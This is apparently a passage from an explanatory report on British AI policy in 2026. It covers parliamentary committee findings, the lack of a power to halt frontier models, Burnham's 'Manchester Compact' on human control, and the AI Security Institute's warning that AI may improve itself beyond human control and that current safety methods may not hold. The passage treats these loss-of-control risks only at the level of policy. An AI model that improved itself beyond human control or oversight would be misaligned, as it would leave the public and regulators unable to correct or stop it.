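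Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about harms that have already happened. The members had heard about sexualised deepfake images of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that most affect ethnic minorities, and programs that flag workers for discipline without good reason. They found that many existing laws may apply to AI but that the result is "patchy and confused", and that large developers can pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. They wanted a single regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had AI laws that were fit for purpose.

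This repeats the roboticists' 2010 agenda and adds a legal penalty. Joanna Bryson had written that institutions would try to escape blame by shifting it to a machine, but the committee found companies shifting it to their customers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including duties of care for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

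In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions".

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most direct treatment of control, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and nothing obliges a company to show it a new model before release, to disclose an incident, or to act when the institute's findings differ from the company's. The committee listed ten gaps. Some match Winfield's concerns, such as the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Others match Bostrom's, such as weak controls on models that companies are still training or using only internally.

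The committee also found that the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and as of 2026 no minister has clear legal authority to do so. This bears on Winfield's 2014 argument, which ended with people failing to pull the plug, a step he thought unlikely.

A British power like this would have limits. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. A British minister could ban a model's sale in Britain but could not stop a company from training one in California. No one can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the files for people to download and run themselves. The committee therefore wanted both an international convention on AI safety and a domestic law, and did not think either would be enough alone.

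### Burnham's statement on human control

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in summer 2026, said in September that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham went further before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees.

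Burnham had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before, and he read out part of it. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

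Burnham was less guarded in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where he said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", after which AI could improve itself in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. Hawking had told the BBC nearly the same thing in December 2014, but had added that humans would be superseded. Unlike Hawking, Burnham had evidence from the companies' own laboratories, and he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about it over the previous weekend.

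The immediate occasion was a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks. Those who had said for years that the danger lay in what people do with AI could cite the attack as evidence, and the prime minister used the same hearing to warn about machines that nobody controls.

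He asked other countries to agree on four points, in what he hopes will become a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

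The first point states the control problem in plain words. The next two are measures from air safety that Winfield had been requesting since 2017, now applied to the machines he least expected to need them. After twelve years of argument over which side should have the government's attention, the prime minister had asked for both sides' measures at once.

Burnham said that humans must always retain control, but in the letter that prompted the plan, his own institute had told him that nobody can yet show how to guarantee this for more powerful systems. If both are right, developers should not build those systems until someone can. The Future of Life Institute drew that conclusion in its statement on superintelligence. Burnham instead asked the companies to be transparent and responsible.

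### What is law, what is voluntary and what is proposed

The table shows how matters stood in early December 2026.

| Status | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A named company answers for how a self-driving car drives; parts are not yet in force |
| Law | Data protection and equality law | People can challenge some automated decisions and discrimination |
| Voluntary | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Companies choose whether to give access |
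| Voluntary | The white paper's principles of 2023 | Existing regulators apply them within their present powers |
| Voluntary | BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 | Designers may follow them |
| Proposed | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours |
| Proposed | The human rights committee's AI bill | A single regulator, duties on developers and some bans |
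| Proposed | The business committee's powers over frontier AI | Access to models, incident reports and a power to halt |
| Proposed | Manchester Compact | International agreement on human control |

The measures in the table that are already law all deal with the sort of harm the roboticists worried about. Long-term risk has been taken up through an institute, a declaration and the prime minister's attention, none of which can compel a company to do anything.

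Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. In its statement, the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention an AI bill. The case for relying on an international agreement is that the most capable models come from abroad, and a national law might drive companies away without making anyone safer. The case against is that Britain could require incident reports from companies that sell there without anyone else's agreement, as the European Union already does.

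Reaching an agreement also takes time, and the Manchester summit is due in November 2027, only four months before the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.
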